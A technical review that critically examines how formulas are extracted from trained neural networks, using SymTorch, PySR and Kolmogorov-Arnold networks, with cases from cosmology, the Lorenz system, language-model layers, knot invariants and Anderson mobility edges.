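Editing a formula can be legitimate. Physicists routinely discard terms that break a symmetry they have reason to trust, and the paper prints both versions, so readers can check the effect. But once someone has edited a formula on physical grounds, its agreement with physical expectations no longer counts as a discovery. The paper later cites the dependence on vᵢ − vⱼ as a sign that the model uses relative speeds. The right evidence for that claim is the unedited formulas, which come close to that dependence.

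### Simulation codes the network had not seen

Research groups have written different programs to simulate the universe, and the results differ slightly. A network can learn the quirks of one program and fail on the others. The network and the edited formula were therefore tested on programs not used in training.

On halos from four other gravity-only programs, with varied values of Ωm, the average error was about 7 per cent for the network and about 8 per cent for the formula. Both had errors of about 7 per cent on halos from IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, two sets of simulations that add gas, stars and black holes. When a different program was used to identify halos in the Gadget simulations, the errors rose to 8.8 per cent for the network and 9.2 per cent for the formula. In this test, the network's estimates were also visibly biased for the catalogues with the smallest halos, and the formula's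 were less biased.

These results are much stronger than a good fit to Gadget alone. The formula relies on something that all the programs reproduce, and its errors are close to the network's throughout. The result is more notable because the same group had earlier found that the relation no longer carried over to other programs when they also gave the network the halos' masses. The halo overdensity formula depends on masses from a single simulation, so it would be worth testing on other programs too.

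### From halos to galaxies

Telescopes can see galaxies but not dark-matter halos, and a large halo may contain several galaxies while a small one has none. The network failed on simulated galaxies, and the formula also failed at first. The constant s, which scales the speeds, was then adjusted separately for each set of simulations.

| Galaxy simulations | Adjusted s (km/s) | Error, all catalogues | Error, 1,000 to 6,000 galaxies |
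|---|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 126.5 | 15.35% | 9.76% |
| IllustrisTNG | 99.6 | 12.85% | 10.34% |
| Magneticum | 147.2 | 6.89% | 7.02% |
| SB28 | 100.0 | 16.17% | 12.24% |
| SIMBA | 122.5 | 8.50% | 8.29% |
| SWIFT-EAGLE | 114.5 | 4.08% | 4.08% |

The last column leaves out catalogues with fewer or more objects than the halo catalogues used in training. The restriction is fair because anyone can count the galaxies in a catalogue without knowing Ωm. It matters because the last formula in the chain sums contributions from every object, and the paper reports that sparse catalogues often gave estimates that were too low.

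Adjusting s is a more serious problem, because the authors chose each value to bring the estimates close to the correct Ωm. The correct Ωm is unknown for real galaxies, and the best s for one set of simulations is almost 50 per cent higher than for another. They acknowledge that they have no settled way to choose s and suggest fitting it on part of the data or averaging over its possible values.

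Some results in the table are stronger evidence than others. Four of the sets contain about a thousand simulations each, with Ωm ranging from 0.1 to 0.5, and SB28 varies 28 properties of the simulated universe at once. Adjusting one constant couldn't keep errors to around 10 per cent across such a range unless the rest of the formula already captured most of the variation in Ωm. The SWIFT-EAGLE result looks like the best but is the weakest evidence, because all of those simulations have an Ωm of 0.3 and the same random starting conditions. The adjustment only had to bring the estimates close to a single number.

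The paper concludes that the formula extrapolates to galaxies better than the network, but it reports the network's galaxy results only without adjusting s, and the formula also failed without that adjustment. The network takes the same standardised speeds as input, so s could have been adjusted for it too. The comparison therefore shows the value of adjusting s, but is little evidence that formulas extrapolate better than networks.

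One further test, closer to the conditions of a real survey, used 100 boxes of the usual size cut from a much larger simulation. The faces of these boxes don't join up, so halos and galaxies near a face lose some of their neighbours. With links of up to 1.35 units in a box of 25, this can affect about 29 per cent of the volume. The estimates of Ωm were all too low, by about 0.19 where the correct value was 0.309. After a constant was added to cancel the shift, the average error was 11.1 per cent. The same shift appeared in 27 smaller simulations once their faces were no longer joined, which supports the explanation that the unjoined faces cause it. Both sets of simulations have an Ωm of about 0.3, so they don't show whether the same correction would work at other values.

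## Putting the formula back into the network

Lemos and colleagues replaced their network's message function with Newton's law and then retrained the masses. SymTorch, the software Tan and colleagues used to repeat the force-law experiments, makes this kind of replacement a routine test. They also tried SymTorch on a chaotic system, on networks trained to obey a known equation, and on a language model.

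A network can still do its job after a formula replaces one of its components, even if the formula doesn't describe that component and isn't the law behind the data. Barez and colleagues warn that the replacement may even contain features the original lacks.

### The steps

Once SymTorch has recorded a component's inputs and outputs, the user may add derived variables, such as the distance between two particles, to make the search easier. PySR then searches for a separate formula for each output number. The selection score determines which formula is used for each output, unless the user sets a complexity. After the formulas replace the component, the user compares the altered network's score with those of the original network and a network with the component ablated, and may then train the other weights with the formulas in place.

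### Lorenz's equations in unfamiliar coordinates

The Lorenz system is a much simplified model of convection in air:

dx/dt = σ(y − x), dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − βz,

where σ, ρ and β are constants. With the usual values, its solutions never repeat, but they stay on a two-lobed shape called the attractor. The system is chaotic, so a tiny error soon ruins a forecast even if the law behind it is nearly perfect. It therefore makes sense to check whether a formula's solutions trace the right shape as well as how closely they follow particular trajectories.

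Tan and colleagues trained a network that described the system in three coordinates of its own, and extracted one equation for each, but the equations don't match Lorenz's. Some of the mismatch is harmless, because the network doesn't have to use x, y and z. If it used x + y and 2z − x, for example, the true law would look different.

But mixing coordinates in this way can't explain the cubic terms in two of the three extracted equations. Lorenz's equations multiply at most two variables together, and that remains true if each variable is replaced by a weighted sum of new ones. So either the network's coordinates are nonlinear functions of the true ones, or the equations contain something that the Lorenz system doesn't.

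The equations still work well as a component of the network. They preserve the attractor's shape, and across 200 new trajectories they predict better than the network they came from, although the paper shows this only in a plot. As with Newton's law in the solar-system rollouts, the improvement means the equations differ from what the network computes.

We can test whether the extracted equations are Lorenz's law in different coordinates without working out what those coordinates are. The average rate at which nearby trajectories separate, for example, is the same in any smooth coordinate system, and for Lorenz's law with the usual constants it is about 0.9 per unit of time. If the extracted equations gave a clearly different rate, they would be wrong in every coordinate system.

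### Networks that already had the equation

A physics-informed network is trained with a loss that penalizes errors on the data and violations of a differential equation that the researcher supplies. The loss sometimes also includes terms for the starting state and the boundaries. Tan and colleagues trained such networks on three systems and replaced each whole network with a formula. In the first version of the paper, one of the three, the heat network, had only ten data points.

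| System | True solution | Extracted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | sin(3.142x) · e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t) |
| Wave | sin(3.142x) · cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) · cos(2.105t) |
| Damped oscillator | 2A · e^(−2t) · cos(19.90t − 0.100) | e^(−2.000t) · cos(19.625t) |

The heat and wave formulas are right in every sense, but they were not discoveries. For heat, the loss already contained the heat equation, the temperature at both ends and the starting profile sin(πx). A student could derive the solution from these by hand, except for one constant, the rate at which heat spreads, which was all the ten points had to supply.

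The experiment shows that supplying the equation allowed the search to recover the solution from the network. A network of the same design, trained on the same ten points without the equation, had a mean squared error about a thousand times larger, and the search could not recover the solution from it.

The oscillator formula is slightly wrong. It lacks the phase of −0.100, and its frequency is 1.4 per cent too low, which compensates for the missing phase. It also has the oscillator already moving at time zero, when the true one starts at rest. The paper lists the formula of complexity 13 for each system. Under the paper's counting rules, adding a phase would raise the oscillator formula's complexity to 15, so the correct form could not have been listed there.

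Researchers can catch this error without knowing the true solution. Substituting the formula into the oscillator's equation shows that the formula describes a spring about 3 per cent too weak. When researchers have an equation they trust, this check is better than a swap because it doesn't depend on the network.

### Replacing layers of a language model

The language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with an MLP in each of its 28 layers. Each MLP takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536, far too many for a formula search. Tan and colleagues first reduced them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. They kept 32 input directions and eight output directions, then searched for eight formulas per layer using 6,000 samples.

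They measured the damage in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words or word pieces. The original model scored 10.79 on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table shows how much perplexity rose when they replaced layers in order, starting with those that replacement affected least.

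| MLPs changed | Formulas | PCA only, MLP kept | MLP removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 |
| 5 | 3.415 | 4.274 | 4.555 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |

With up to three layers changed, the formulas reduce performance almost exactly as much as PCA alone. Tan and colleagues conclude that the PCA reduction causes nearly all of this loss and the formulas add little. But with one to seven layers changed, the formulas avoid only about a fifth to a third of the performance loss caused by removing the MLPs altogether.

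Even that may overstate what the formulas contribute. PCA here restores the layer's average output, so eight formulas that always returned zero would still supply that average. The right baseline is therefore the MLP's average output, which the paper doesn't test. The paper also describes removing the MLP as replacing it with an identity function. If the code does this literally, the layer outputs its input instead of contributing nothing, which could make the control perform worse than it should.

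When four or more layers are replaced, the formulas do better than the reduced MLPs they were fitted to, by 3.7 points at seven layers. Faithful copies would only match the MLPs, so the formulas may be leaving out variation that hurts performance once several layers have been reduced. If so, they would be useful as replacements in the network but would describe the reduced MLPs poorly.

The table also omits the worst failures because of the order of replacement. In the second layer, PCA alone raised perplexity by 4.8, but adding the formulas raised it by 1,982. One possible cause is a formula that gives enormous values on inputs unlike its 6,000 samples, since the allowed operators included reciprocals and exponentials.

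A linear map, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, might work as well as a formula. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced single MLPs with linear maps in GPT-2 Medium, an older model. This raised perplexity by only 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in most of the first two thirds of the layers. The smallest increase from a formula replacement in Qwen was 4.1 per cent. The models differ too much for a direct comparison, and a linear map with a million weights is no easier to read than an MLP. But Tan and colleagues don't report a linear map from the 32 reduced inputs to the eight outputs, so it isn't clear that the formulas' sines and reciprocals help.

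PCA assumes that the directions with the most variation matter most. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. In the first layer of llama-160m, a linear map explained 96 per cent of the variance in the MLP's output, but replacing the MLP with that map raised perplexity by 76 points from about 41. In GPT-2's first layer, a map with an R² of only 0.79 raised perplexity by 2.6. In another GPT-2 layer, one direction accounted for almost all the variance, so the overall R² was 0.996 even though the median R² for individual output dimensions was 0.16.

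Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the Qwen formulas were also fitted and tested on the same kind of text, in this case encyclopedia articles. When Friedman and colleagues simplified models trained to complete Java code, the simplified versions were less faithful to the originals on other programming languages. The Qwen formulas could likewise be less faithful on other kinds of text.

### A spike in the multiplication formula

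Tan and colleagues also fitted formulas to the answers of a whole language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on simple arithmetic. They did not put these formulas back into anything. For the product of two three-digit numbers a and b, the first version of the paper gives

b · (a + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin a)).

The correct formula, ab, was on the search's list but was not selected. The paper takes this as a sign that the model mostly multiplies correctly but makes some systematic errors.

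With the printed constants, the extra term changes the product by about 1 per cent or less for nearly every a from 100 to 999. The exceptions are 132, 223, 842 and 933, where sin a is almost exactly 1.66/31.3, so the denominator is close to zero and the term jumps into the hundreds or thousands. Most likely the model gave a wildly wrong answer to at least one question containing one of these numbers, and the search found a sine term that spikes at that number. Testing the model on new questions with the same four numbers would show whether it fails on all of them.

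### Why training after the swap weakens the test

In the Lorenz experiment, Tan and colleagues also kept the formulas fixed and trained the rest of the network further. The test error fell by 19 per cent, from 15.65 to 12.66. This lower error is poor evidence that the formulas describe the original component, because the rest of the network can change its coordinates to suit the formulas.

The odd-and-even network from the start of the report is an extreme case of this. Replacing its component with n + 0.25 removed all the information about whether n was odd. But the next layer also received n by another route, so with further training and enough units, it could learn to tell odd from even by itself, and the network would be right every time despite the useless formula.

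Experiments on model stitching show the same effect in real networks. Stitching joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small connecting layer. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, András Balogh and Jelasity (2024) compared two ways of training this layer. (Peter Balogh, who is cited for the linear maps, is a different person.) One method trains the layer so that the stitched network gives the right final answers, and the other fits the layer's output to the activations that the second part normally receives.

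They then tested which layer of an image classifier was the best substitute for each of its layers. The best substitute should always be the layer itself. Direct fitting gave that result every time in both designs they tested, but connectors trained on the task gave it only 64 per cent of the time in one design and 24 per cent in the other. They attribute this to training, which finds abnormal activations that happen to produce good answers.

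Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, went further and removed the first network. For each of the ten digits they generated a random list of numbers, then made thousands of noisy copies of it. They trained a connector from these copies to a digit classifier, which then sorted them at least as accurately as it normally sorted images. Each digit's copies formed their own cluster, so they did identify the digit, but they had nothing to do with the shapes the classifier had learned to recognise. Only the connector was trained in this experiment. Continuing to train everything except the formula, as SymTorch allows, gives a network much more room to compensate for errors in the formula.

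Further training can also improve the score for reasons unrelated to the swap. Whipp replaced MLPs with linear maps, trained only the replacement for 200 steps, and, as a control, trained the original MLP in the same way. The figures are changes in perplexity from the untouched model, so a negative figure is an improvement.

| Layer | Linear map, untrained | Linear map, trained | Original MLP, trained |
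|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, second | +0.77 | −6.92 | −20.70 |
| GPT-2, eleventh | +4.70 | +2.02 | −20.39 |
| llama-160m, second | +16.21 | −5.64 | −16.01 |

Compared with the last column, the llama linear map is more than ten points worse, though without that column it would appear to improve on the MLP. Whipp attributes the apparent improvement to the models not having been trained on Wikipedia, so that any training on its articles helped. Peter Balogh found the same pattern after putting fixed linear maps in four layers of GPT-2 Medium and fine-tuning the rest of the model. Perplexity ended 10.2 per cent below the original model's, but fine-tuning without any replacement lowered it by 14.8 per cent.

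The Qwen results don't have this problem, because Tan and colleagues did no training after the swap. They suggest such training as a next step, to reverse some of the increase in perplexity. If someone tries it, the original model should get the same training, and so should a copy with each replaced MLP fixed at its average output. If that copy recovers as much as the one with the formulas, the formulas have contributed nothing.

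## Turning the curves of a Kolmogorov-Arnold network into a formula

The components in the previous sections had several inputs, so PySR had to search over formulas in several variables. In *KAN* (2024), Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed a network that makes the search much easier. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) consists of components with one input and one output, so one can plot each component as a curve and compare it with a list of familiar functions.

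### Curves on edges, sums at nodes

Where an ordinary network has a weight on each connection and a fixed nonlinear function at each node, a KAN has a learned curve on each connection, or edge, and its nodes only add. If φⱼᵢ is the curve on the edge from node i to node j, the value of node j is

xⱼ = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ).

Each curve is mainly a spline, a chain of cubic pieces that join smoothly. Training adjusts the spline's coefficients as it does ordinary weights. The spline covers only the range of inputs that reach its edge in the network.

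For example, a KAN can compute exp(sin(πx) + y²) with three edges. One edge computes sin(πx) and another computes y². A node adds the results, and the third edge applies the exponential. Multiplication is more awkward because nodes can only add. A small KAN trained to multiply learned to use the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²), a correct but unexpected formula.

The name comes from Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, who proved that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from one-variable functions and addition, in two layers. But those one-variable functions can be too jagged for any spline to learn, so the theorem doesn't guarantee readable curves. Liu and colleagues use more layers, hoping that most functions in science will then need only smooth curves.

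### Removing edges

A formula with dozens of curves would be unreadable, so training includes a penalty that favours few active edges. The size of an edge is the average absolute value of its output. The penalty adds up the sizes of all edges, as the L1 penalty did for messages, and adds an entropy term for each layer:

S = −Σ p · log p,

where p is an edge's share of the total size of its layer. S is zero if one edge has the whole total and largest if all edges have equal shares. Without this term, the trained networks contained many duplicate curves.

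Pruning then deletes every hidden node whose largest incoming edge or largest outgoing edge has a size below 0.01. The result still depends partly on the random seed, and some seeds can leave a larger network than necessary.

### From a curve to a named function

The next step replaces each remaining curve with a function from a library that includes powers, exponentials, sines and several S-shaped curves. The inputs and outputs of an edge may be shifted and stretched, so the program fits

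y ≈ c·f(ax + b) + d

for each function f. It tries many values of a and b on a grid and finds c and d by linear regression. It then ranks the functions by R². The user can choose one from the list or let the program take the top one for every edge. With the functions fixed, further training adjusts all the constants together to fit the original data.

The R² in this ranking measures how well a function matches the learned curve, not how well it fits the data. The ranking also doesn't account for complexity, unlike PySR's selection score.

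Liu and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on exp(sin(πx) + y²), starting from a KAN with five hidden nodes. Pruning leaves one node and three edges. A hypothetical user recognises the three remaining curves as a sine, a square and an exponential. After retraining, the program prints 1.0e^(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)), which is the correct formula.

The software's tutorial, *Example 4*, shows that this works only if the network is very accurate. It lists the rankings after a short first round of training and after a second round without the penalty. In the table, cosh is the hyperbolic cosine (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2, a U-shaped curve, and tanh is an S-shaped curve.

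| Correct function | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1st, R² 0.998 | 1st, R² 0.99999 |
| Square | 2nd, 0.989 (cosh: 0.991) | 1st, 0.9999997 (cosh: 0.99999) |
| Exponential | 10th, 0.991 (sine: 0.9996) | 1st, 0.999999 (tanh: 0.9999) |

After the first round, the automatic choice would have been wrong on two of three edges, with R² values that most researchers would accept without question.

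Restricting the library can hide this problem. *kan package*, the software's documentation, shows the same example with the full library, which gives a sine, a cosh and an arctangent. A library of only the exponential, the sine and the square gives the correct functions, although the square and the exponential have lower R² values than the wrong functions they replace (0.9963 against 0.9978 for the square, and 0.9980 against 0.9997 for the exponential). The software found the correct formula because the user had removed the wrong functions that fitted better.

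In the tutorial, the error after retraining is a better test of the formula than R². With the correct functions, retraining reduced the typical error on test data to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. With cosh in place of the square, the error stayed at about 0.0013. When the data are noiseless and the library contains the right functions, an error that stays well above that limit after retraining shows that something in the formula is wrong.

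This test compares the formula with the data, not with the network. The network's error was about 0.005, so the final formula is more accurate than the network and only approximates what the network computes. The same was true of Newton's law in the solar-system rollouts. Even if a formula matches the curve on each edge, the whole network may not still work once formulas replace the curves. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) and other later methods address this problem.

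### Why R² can't identify a function

Suppose the correct function on an edge is x² and its inputs lie between −1 and 1. Consider the rival

g(x) = (2/a²)(1 − cos ax).

The cosine has the series 1 − (ax)²/2 + (ax)⁴/24 − …, so

g(x) = x² − a²x⁴/12 + ….

With a = 0.1, the two functions differ by at most 0.00083, and R² is about 0.999999 if the inputs are spread evenly. The program's search would also include the rival function, because it equals 200 − 200 cos(0.1x), and a cosine is a shifted sine. If the program adjusts c and d for the best fit, R² rises to about 0.99999995.

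Requiring a higher R² doesn't help, because reducing a brings the rival arbitrarily close to x². A learned curve also has errors, and if they are larger than 0.001, they can easily decide which function ranks first. But the two functions differ greatly outside the range. At x = 10, x² is 100 and the rival is 92. At x = 63, x² is almost 4,000 and the rival is close to zero.

The tutorial has a similar case with sin(πx) on inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, where the sine is almost a straight line. The sine scores 0.99999 and the straight line 0.99998.

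The tutorial also reports that the program can still recognise a sine over a full period when the data are very noisy, but its code adds the noise incorrectly. It pairs each x with the same 101 random values, so the noise only shifts the whole curve by a constant. The sine's R² is therefore the same with and without noise to ten decimal places. The test provides no evidence about ordinary noise, which differs at each point.

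KANs do poorly at symbolic regression without human guidance. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in the conference version of *KAN* that KANs ranked second to last on GEOBENCH, a symbolic regression benchmark. They attribute this to the network's ability to fit functions that have no short formula, and they recommend using KANs interactively. In both of their scientific examples, the user makes many of the decisions.

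### The signature of a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, quantities that stay the same however one deforms the loop without cutting it. The signature σ is an algebraic invariant and is always an even integer. Other invariants come from the geometry of the space around the knot, including the longitudinal translation λ, a real number, and the meridional translation μ, a complex number with real part μᵣ and imaginary part μᵢ.

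Mathematicians working with the company DeepMind had already found how these are related. Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, goes through the steps. An ordinary network trained on 2.7 million knots predicted the signature from about 12 geometric invariants with 78 per cent accuracy, and an analysis of the network singled out λ, μᵣ and μᵢ. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope:

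slope = Re(λ/μ) = λμᵣ / (μᵣ² + μᵢ²).

The signature is roughly half the slope. The first conjecture about how far the signature can differ from half the slope failed on a special class of knots. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) proved a revised version in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, whose bound depends on two further geometric invariants. Davis argues that conventional statistics would probably have been enough to find the three variables.

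Liu and colleagues gave 17 invariants to a KAN with about 200 adjustable numbers. It predicted the signature with 81.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.0 per cent for DeepMind's network, which had about 300,000. Another group soon reached 80 per cent with an ordinary network that had only 60 adjustable numbers, so this isn't a special strength of KANs. The KAN's largest edge was the one for μᵣ, which alone gave 65.0 per cent accuracy, while μᵢ alone gave 43.8. The slope formula explains this, because the sign of the slope depends only on μᵣ.

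To get formulas, they trained further KANs on just λ, μᵣ and μᵢ.

| Source | Formula | Accuracy | r² with signature | r² with slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | λμᵣ / (μᵣ² + μᵢ²) | 83.1% | 0.946 | 1 |
| KAN, 1 layer | sine, absolute value and exponential | 62.6% | 0.837 | 0.897 |
| KAN, 2 layers | tangent of nested exponentials | 71.9% | 0.871 | 0.934 |
| KAN, 2 layers, wider | sines, tangents, arctangents and nested exponentials | 84.0% | 0.947 | 0.997 |
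| The same, refitted as a ratio of polynomials | 4.76λμᵣ / (3.09μᵢ + 6.05μᵣ² + 3.54μᵢ²) | 82.8% | 0.946 | 0.997 |
| Two KANs, one divided by the other | (2.94 − 2.92(1 − 0.10μᵣ)²) / (0.32(0.18 − μᵣ)² + 5.36(1 − 0.04λ)² + 0.50) | 77.8% | 0.925 | 0.977 |

The r² columns must be squared correlations, which ignore scale, because the slope is about twice the signature.

The most accurate formula in the table is also the least readable. Its values follow the slope almost perfectly, but it takes up several lines and does not resemble the expression for the slope. The fifth formula does resemble it, but only after the authors had assumed a ratio of polynomials, which is the form of the known answer. In the slope, μᵣ² and μᵢ² have equal weights, so the denominator is the squared length of μ and the expression simplifies to Re(λ/μ). The fifth formula gives them weights of 6.05 and 3.54 and adds a term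 in μᵢ, so it loses this geometric meaning.

The last formula ignores μᵢ, and Liu and colleagues present it as a simpler alternative that loses little accuracy. Unlike the slope, which is proportional to λ, this formula grows in size only up to λ = 25 and then shrinks. It would be worth testing on knots with larger λ than those in the training data.

None of these formulas can pass the test from the toy example, because the slope doesn't determine the signature exactly. Even the best formula leaves errors, so an error that stops falling no longer means that a function is wrong.

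### Looking for relations without a target

Liu and colleagues also searched for relations among all 18 invariants, including the signature, without choosing one to predict. They made fake knots by shuffling each invariant separately across the dataset, which breaks any relation between them. A KAN then learned to tell real knots from fake ones. They fixed its last curve as a bell curve centred on zero, so the network could recognise real knots only by finding curves gᵢ for which

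Σᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ) ≈ 0

on real data. They trained 200 networks, using 100 seeds and two penalty strengths, and sorted the results into three groups.

The first group relates the signature to μᵣ and λ, as before. The third relates the length of a short closed path to another invariant, the injectivity radius r. The curves suggested that the two are proportional, but a scatter plot showed only that the length never exceeds 2r, a bound the authors describe as well known. This kind of network can express only equations, so the plot was needed to reveal the inequality.

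For the second group, the curves looked like logarithms, and the paper gives the relation as V = μᵣλ, where V is the volume of a region called the cusp. The authors state that this is true by definition, but the formula seems to use the real part of μ where it should use the imaginary part, μᵢ. The boundary of the cusp is a parallelogram with its edges joined, and its sides are λ, along the real axis, and μ. Its area is therefore λμᵢ, and V is half of that. Also, μᵣ is negative for some knots, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. The network may well have found the correct relation and the authors misnamed the variable.

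Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they found nothing new about knots.

### Mobility edges

The second case, from physics, concerns Anderson localization, in which an electron's wave stays trapped in one place in a disordered material instead of spreading through it. In some systems, whether the wave is trapped depends on its energy, and the energy that separates the two outcomes is called the mobility edge.

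Liu and colleagues simulated three models of a chain of atoms whose energies vary in a pattern that never exactly repeats. Physicists had already derived an exact formula for each model's mobility edge, the boundary between waves that are spread out and waves that are trapped. The researchers calculated how widely each wave spreads and trained a KAN to classify waves as spread out or trapped. They fixed the last curve as a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, so that the boundary lies where its input, g, is zero. Setting a formula for g to zero then gives the mobility edge.

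In the first model, they assumed that g has the form λ − h(E), where E is the energy and λ is now the strength of the pattern. That left one curve, h, to learn. They compared the learned curve with the theory on a plot and did not extract a formula.

The second model has an extra constant α, and its mobility edge is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0. The trained KAN correctly ignored a fourth input, the phase of the pattern. Most of its curves looked straight or quadratic, so Alice, the hypothetical user, allowed only those two types. The result was

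1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0,

with 99.0 per cent accuracy. The paper suggests that she could cross out the small terms and round the coefficients to small integers to get close to the correct answer. Dividing by 21.06 and dropping the small terms gives αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 = 0, which rounds to αE + 2λ − 3 = 0. The variables are right but the constant is wrong.

Dropping the small terms also makes the boundary less accurate. When α = 0, the true boundary is at λ = 1 for every energy. The full formula puts it at 1.04 for E = 2 and 1.10 for E = −2, while the formula without the small terms puts it at 1.21. The accuracy of 99.0 per cent hardly reflects such differences, because a misplaced boundary misclassifies only the waves that lie between it and the true one.

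The third model's mobility edge is E + eᵖ − λ cosh p = 0, where p controls how fast the links between atoms weaken with distance. Alice had to intervene more with this model. Her first network reached only about 75 per cent accuracy, so she switched to a larger one.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact theory | 98.6% |
| Trained KAN, before any formula | 98.4% |
| Formula with all functions chosen automatically | 97.1% |
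| Formula with some functions set by hand | 97.7% |
| Formula with cosh for the curves in p | 96.6% |
| Formula with quadratics for the curves in p | 95.4% |

(The text of the paper gives 96.9 per cent for the cosh version.)

Alice might guess cosh, which appears in the true formula. The resulting formula is more accurate than the quadratic but less accurate than both formulas above it in the table, so someone choosing by accuracy would reject it. It also contains cosh(0.11p + 0.4) and the square of cosh(0.53p + 0.16) instead of the theory's λ cosh p, so guessing the right function didn't produce the right formula.

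Alice is supposed to be a new doctoral student who doesn't know the three formulas, but the authors who made her choices knew them. A fairer test would give the trained networks to physicists who had never seen the formulas.

### Changes in the follow-up

The same group's next paper, *KAN 2.0* (2024), gives users more ways to guide the process. It adds nodes that multiply, so a network trained on xy needs one such node and straight lines instead of a combination of squares.

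The paper also changes how the software measures an edge's importance. The size of an edge's outputs may be misleading, because later layers might not use them. The new score starts from the final output and works backwards, dividing each node's importance among its incoming edges according to how much their outputs vary. Other new tools let users test whether a function splits into separate sums or products, start training with few connections, and return to a saved version of the network to try a different hypothesis.

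In one example, a network for relativistic mass used two quantities, either of which might have been enough: β, the speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and γ = 1/√(1 − β²). The researchers removed each in turn and retrained the network. The error was 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ with β alone and 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ with γ alone, so the comparison correctly favoured γ. This is stronger evidence than a ranking of curves because it measures how well the whole network works under each hypothesis.

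The software now considers simplicity as well as fit when it suggests functions, but its suggestions can still be wrong. For the kinetic energy of a fast particle, the correct function on one edge was x^(−1/2), but x^(1/2) had a slightly higher R². The researchers chose x^(−1/2) because the energy must grow without limit as the particle approaches the speed of light, and of the two functions, only x^(−1/2) does that.

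Users can also convert a formula they already trust into a KAN and train it further. The researchers tried this on the forces inside a stretched elastic material, starting from the law for small deformations. For one of the force components, training only added small corrections to that law, and the final formula had an error of 7 × 10⁻³. Training a network from random curves instead produced almost exactly the right formula, with an error of 6 × 10⁻⁹. The researchers suspect that the small-deformation law lies near a poor solution that training could not escape.

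## Where formulas from Kolmogorov-Arnold networks go wrong

In the tutorial example, the wrong functions ranked first because the network wasn't accurate enough yet. An accurate KAN can also yield a wrong formula, because training improves the network as a whole, while the usual extraction method chooses a function for each curve separately. Papers on this problem mostly measure how well the final formula predicts or how readable the curves are, and few report how often the correct formula was recovered.

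### Accurate networks with curves that have no name

In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2026) trained a KAN with a multiplication node on sin(x)/x. The obvious solution multiplies one curve for sin x by another for 1/x. The network predicted accurately, but no short expression matched any of its curves.

Symbolic fidelity is the share of a network's active curves that a short formula can match. The formula is a sum of at most J library functions, each shifted and stretched, and it must fit the curve with an R² of at least 1 − ε² for a chosen tolerance ε. The sin(x)/x network scored 0 per cent.

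The share of a KAN's curves that formulas can match depends heavily on the tolerance, so a lenient threshold can make a network look readable. In a KAN with 448 curves that predicts the strength of concrete, single functions matched about 26 per cent of the active curves at an R² of 0.99, but typically none at 0.9999. Sums of three functions matched 83 per cent at 0.99.

A KAN can learn curves that have no names because it can split the same function between its layers in many ways. Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025) prove several versions of this in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*. (Wei Liu is not the Liu who led the original KAN work.) Suppose a network passes one variable through an inner curve ψ and then an outer curve g. For any continuous, strictly increasing function h, the network can use h(ψ) and g(h⁻¹) instead without changing its output.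 More data can therefore bring the network's output closer to the truth without bringing its curves closer to any particular functions.

They also prove that the curves are unique up to shifts and stretches when the network has a single hidden node that adds at least two varying inputs, and its outer curve always rises or always falls. A sine curve, for example, could then be replaced only by a shifted or stretched sine. The popular demonstration exp(sin(πx) + y²) meets these conditions once pruning has left one hidden node, so success there is little evidence about larger networks.

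Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, trained a KAN with one more layer than necessary on sin(x + y²). It fitted fairly well, but none of its curves resembled a part of the formula. When training could also remove edges, the first curves came to resemble x and y², but the sine was still split between two consecutive curves. Naming each of those two curves would require two functions whose composition is a sine, and a library of familiar functions may contain neither.

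### Fitting the edges separately

Harvey, Ruehle and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Regression with Multimodal Large Language Models and Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, replaced the function library with a language model. GPT-4o takes a plot of a curve and outputs a candidate formula, an ordinary optimiser fits the constants, and a genetic algorithm repeats the process with the better candidates. The program does this for every edge of a KAN, composes and simplifies the results, and refits all the constants.

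The second fit is necessary because the best constants for each curve need not be the best for the composed formula. For exp(sin(πx) + y²), the separate fits gave

0.373 sin(3.142x) + 0.170, 0.373y² − 0.166, and −0.031 − 0.050z + 1.018e^(2.651z),

where z is the sum of the first two. The constants 0.170 and −0.166 mean nothing individually, since only their sum reaches the next curve. The term −0.050z is spurious.

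The printed constants also show how an error in z, the input to the last curve, affects the output. Where the output is largest, about 7.4, the curve has a slope of about 20, so an error of 0.01 in z changes the output by 0.2. Where the output is smallest, the same error changes it by only 0.01. The R² of an inner curve counts both errors equally, so it doesn't measure how much each one changes the output.

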